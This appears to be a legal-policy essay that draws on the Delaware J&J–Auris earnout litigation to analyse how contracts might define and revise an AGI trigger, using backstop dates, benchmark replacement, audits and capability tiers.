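| Clearance of iPlatform for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure | $400 million | End of 2021 |
| Clearance of iPlatform for four broader groups of procedures | $150 million each | End of 2023 |
| Clearance of either robot for a procedure inside the digestive tract | $150 million | End of 2023 |
| Clearance of Monarch for two further uses | $100 million each | End of 2020 and of 2022 |
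| Robot sales of $575 million, then $1.65 billion | $500 million each | End of 2022 and of 2024 |

The contract specified a "510(k) premarket notification" for every clearance. This is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Novel devices go through the De Novo route, which is usually slower.

J&J promised to put as much effort into the clearances as it usually put into its own "priority" devices. It could consider ten factors, including safety and profitability, but it could not consider the cost of the payments or act to avoid them. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) describes how, within days of the closing, J&J set iPlatform against its own robot, Verb, in a contest of seven difficult operations. More than 80 Auris staff left their planned work to prepare an early prototype.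 iPlatform won, and J&J then moved over 200 Verb employees onto it to build a combined machine, although it forecast that this would take a year longer. When the chief executive asked why the combination was worth less than the two robots separately, the finance chief replied that the value improved once he considered the effect on the contingent payment.

In August 2019 the FDA told the companies that first-generation robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route. J&J's regulatory staff expected little delay from De Novo. Even so, in April 2020 J&J wrote the value of all the milestones down to zero, which gave it an accounting gain of about $984 million. It abandoned iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

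Fortis Advisors sued for Auris's former shareholders. In 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for business disputes, found that J&J had broken its promise of effort. To calculate damages, the judge multiplied each missed iPlatform payment by the chance of success that the parties had estimated before the merger:

0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × $750 million = $900 million

The $400 million milestone had become impossible to meet as written because iPlatform could not get its first clearance through 510(k). The judge used the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten term in every Delaware contract, to fill the gap and treated De Novo approval as equivalent to 510(k) clearance.

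On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part. The covenant covers only events the parties could not have anticipated, and the FDA had warned Auris before signing that 510(k) might be unavailable. De Novo already existed, so the parties could have added "or any alternative pathway". *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, reports that $300 million of the trial award concerned this milestone.

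The later milestones still applied because a robot approved through De Novo could serve as the comparison device for its own later 510(k) applications. J&J therefore had to work towards them, if necessary by seeking De Novo approval first. The appeal court also upheld a finding of fraud. J&J's chief executive had described a $100 million Monarch milestone as highly certain, ten days after J&J's deal team learned of a patient's death and an FDA investigation that threatened the milestone. Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

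### What carries over to AI

Naming a benchmark in a contract is like naming the 510(k) route. If the hospital licence ended at a score of 85 per cent on a particular test and the test's owner withdrew it, a Delaware court would probably not substitute a successor. The court would ask whether the parties could have foreseen the withdrawal, even if they thought it unlikely. Leading AI tests have stayed useful for about a year, so the parties could hardly deny that the withdrawal was foreseeable.

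The Delaware Supreme Court relied on an older case that is even closer to AI. A partnership agreement barred one partner from competing in "Cellular Service", which it defined by the licences of the time. When the government later created a new class of licence for personal communications, the court refused to extend the ban to it. In another case, the drug maker Glaxo owed royalties until the last valid claim of certain patents expired, and the contract did not count claims that Glaxo had disclaimed. Glaxo disclaimed a patent and stopped paying, and the court allowed this. A supplier with similar power over the definition of AGI could use it the same way.

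If a contract leaves a central matter to one party's judgement, Delaware law requires that party to exercise its judgement reasonably and in good faith. A supplier's board with the power to declare AGI would therefore have to believe its declaration, although the customer would have trouble proving that the board did not.

The fraud ruling also has a parallel in AGI contracts. Suppose the supplier assures the customer during negotiations that AGI is at least ten years away, while its internal tests suggest two. Even if the contract omits the assurance, the customer might have a claim, unless the customer has agreed not to rely on such statements.

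The duty of effort transfers less well to AI contracts. The judge could compare iPlatform with Velys, an orthopaedic robot that J&J had treated as a priority and never put through a contest or a merger. A developer's leading model may have no such comparison. The incentives also differ, because J&J would have had to pay for success, whereas the supplier in the licence gains from the trigger. Both control the work, but the supplier is more likely to exaggerate its progress than to obstruct it. J&J was more like a developer whose safety duties begin at a threshold, or a company that buys an AI laboratory and owes its founders a bonus for AGI.

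The largest difference is that the FDA, rather than J&J or Auris, decided whether a robot had clearance, and no comparable agency certifies general intelligence. Reuters makes a similar comparison with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. Vague terms in early bonds led to long disputes, including one that lasted five years after a hurricane in 2008, and the market has since moved towards measurements such as the wind speed at a named place. Unlike wind speed, an AI system's test score can be raised by training the system for the test.

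Even an outside regulator did not prevent the J&J dispute, because J&J never submitted iPlatform for approval and the FDA had nothing to rule on. The lawsuit was about why the robot was not ready, and it lasted more than five years and involved 1.5 million documents. If a finding at the end of the hospital licence's fourth year led to a lawsuit of that length, the case would finish in the tenth year.

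### Backstop dates

A backstop date changes the parties' rights on a fixed day, whether or not the trigger has been met. Suppose the hospital company's right to new models at the fixed price ends after seven years at the latest. A false trigger at the end of the fourth year would then cost the customer three years of access instead of six, or $90 million instead of $180 million. A system that meets the definition but never passes the tests would cost the supplier at most $1.35 billion over those three years, half of what it would lose without the date.

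The parties have less reason to fight over the tests, even though the tests are no more accurate than before. As the seventh year approaches, a dispute about the meaning of AGI becomes worth less than the legal fees. Microsoft and OpenAI went further in April 2026 by adopting fixed dates, so that no money depended on the definition.

With this protection, the customer loses its fixed price for the last three years, which are worth $90 million to it, even if no capable system exists after seven years. In effect, the ten-year licence becomes a seven-year one that may end early. But the customer knows about this loss when it signs and can ask for a lower fee.

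A deadline after which a right lapses instead gives the paying party a reason to delay. J&J owed $400 million if iPlatform received its first clearance by the end of 2021, and nothing if it came a day later, so a short delay could save the whole sum. Reducing the payment in steps weakens this incentive. If the $400 million had fallen by $10 million for each month of delay, J&J would have saved $120 million by taking an extra year.

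### Ways to revise the line

| Method | Who chooses the new line | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Nobody | Both sides know the rule for the whole term | The proxy stops tracking the capability |
| Delegated updating | A regulator or standing committee | It can respond within months | The delegate may favour one side or act unpredictably |
| Replacement benchmark | A tester, under rules agreed in advance | Measurement continues when a test wears out | The same score may mean something different |
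| Scheduled renegotiation | The parties | They can use what they have learned | One side may refuse every change |

Fixed text suits a short-term contract or a proxy that stays accurate for a long time. It is risky in a law unless someone can amend the figure quickly. The European Commission can do this, but California's technology department can't.

A contract that adopts a replacement benchmark may have to convert its threshold, even if the tester is honest. Aguilera Briones praises the move from the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests to the second, because the organisers announced the change, justified it in public and applied it only to later results. But the second version was so much harder that scores on the two were not comparable, so a contract could not have kept the same threshold without changing the level of ability it required.

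Renegotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the old line stays in force, the party it favours has no reason to agree to a new one. If the licence ends, a supplier that wants to leave early can refuse every proposal. One solution is to let an arbitrator choose between the two sides' final offers, without changing either. Each side then has a reason to make a moderate offer, because the arbitrator would probably reject an extreme one.

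### An audit and a set of tiers

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for deciding whether a definition is fit for public use. It has two parts. An assessor grades the definition low, partial or high on whether:

- competent people could test it and agree on the result;
- it requires breadth across different fields;
- it states whether the system must act autonomously;
- it specifies the standard or group for comparison;
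- the rule keeps its meaning over time.

The assessor does not add up the grades. OpenAI's charter definition gets five partials. The definition based on human mental abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, gets three highs and two partials.

The second part is the audit of who writes, gains from, certifies and may revise a definition, and whether anyone can check or appeal the verdict. In the one-sentence hospital licence, both companies wrote the term, both have money at stake, and nobody certifies anything. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate from the grades so that a well-made test cannot obscure a biased decision-maker. On this view, countries that adopt foreign definitions should at least keep the ability to dispute them and refuse revisions. A customer that accepts its supplier's definition could ask for the same.

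The procedure is untested outside its author's own examples. Nobody knows whether two assessors would give the same grades, and nobody has observed an institution using it. Aguilera Briones acknowledges these limits and discloses a professional interest in seeing the idea adopted.

The second proposal would require a system to be stable as well as broad. Reynolds suggests three measures of stability: whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths when test conditions change, retains what someone taught it in an earlier session, and corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. A drafter could turn these into tiers, as in this invented example.

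| Tier | Breadth | Stability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 per cent of the listed tasks | Similar result after thirty days | The supplier must share its test records |
| 2 | 90 per cent | It also remembers the hospital's procedures | The fixed price ends |
| 3 | 90 per cent in every department | It also corrects most of its errors | Access to new models ends |

Each tier joins two tests and requires both, so it reduces false triggers and produces more missed ones. The measures themselves also need work. For the pattern of strengths, Reynolds averages the correlation r between the original scores and those under changed conditions, then calculates

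(1 + r) / 2

A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so the index would still be 1, its maximum, if every score fell by half. If a system scored almost the same in every field, the tiny differences would be mostly noise and r could be close to zero. The index would therefore do badly on the evenly capable system that an AGI clause is meant to detect. Reynolds recommends reporting other measures of similarity too. One of them, cosine similarity, works for even scores but would not detect a fall by half in every score, so a contract would need minimum scores as well. Like the audit, the tiers have no record of use in a contract or law.

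### The hospital licence, redrafted

The original term was "This licence ends when the supplier achieves AGI." An invented replacement might be:

> The customer's right to new models at the fixed price ends 180 days after the agreed testing firm certifies that a model on sale has met two conditions. The model must have completed 90 per cent of the listed tasks in two tests thirty days apart, and it must have done the work of the customer's billing office for three months as well as the office's median clerk. The right ends after seven years at the latest. The customer keeps the models it already uses.

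The contract no longer contains or needs the word "AGI". Further terms would cover audits, disputes and new task lists. Almost every term that reduces one kind of error increases the other.

| Added term | Error it reduces | Error it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Task list and office trial, both required | False triggers from a system that only does well on tests | Missed triggers, when a capable system fails one of them |
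| Second test after thirty days | False triggers from a lucky or brittle result | Missed triggers from an unlucky second result |
| Either party may request one test a year | Missed triggers when the supplier stays silent | False triggers, through repeated attempts |
| Audit of all test runs | False triggers from selective reporting | Missed triggers, if gaps in the records void an honest pass |
| Customer's staff must cooperate with the trial | Missed triggers from obstruction | False triggers, if staff quietly fix the system's mistakes |
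| New task list every second year, with a converted threshold | Missed triggers after a test becomes unusable | False triggers, if the conversion sets the new threshold too low |
| 180 days' notice, and old models kept | The cost of a false trigger | Missed triggers, in effect, since every correct finding applies half a year late |
| Disputed money in escrow | Missed triggers from stalling | False triggers that a customer short of cash accepts |
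| Backstop after seven years | Missed triggers that last for years | False triggers, if no capable system exists by then |

The new terms mostly favour the customer. With the task list alone and the error rates used above, testing an incapable system at the end of the fourth year would cost the customer an average of $18 million (10 per cent of $180 million). Under the new terms, a false trigger has a 1 per cent chance and takes away two and a half years of access worth $75 million, so the average cost is less than $1 million. If the system is capable, the supplier's expected loss from a missed trigger rises from $90 million to $162 million for each year between tests.

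The supplier would want something in return, such as a higher fee or a threshold of 85 per cent. The customer could answer that the backstop may cost it $90 million, and ask for a fee cut of about $13 million a year over the seven years.
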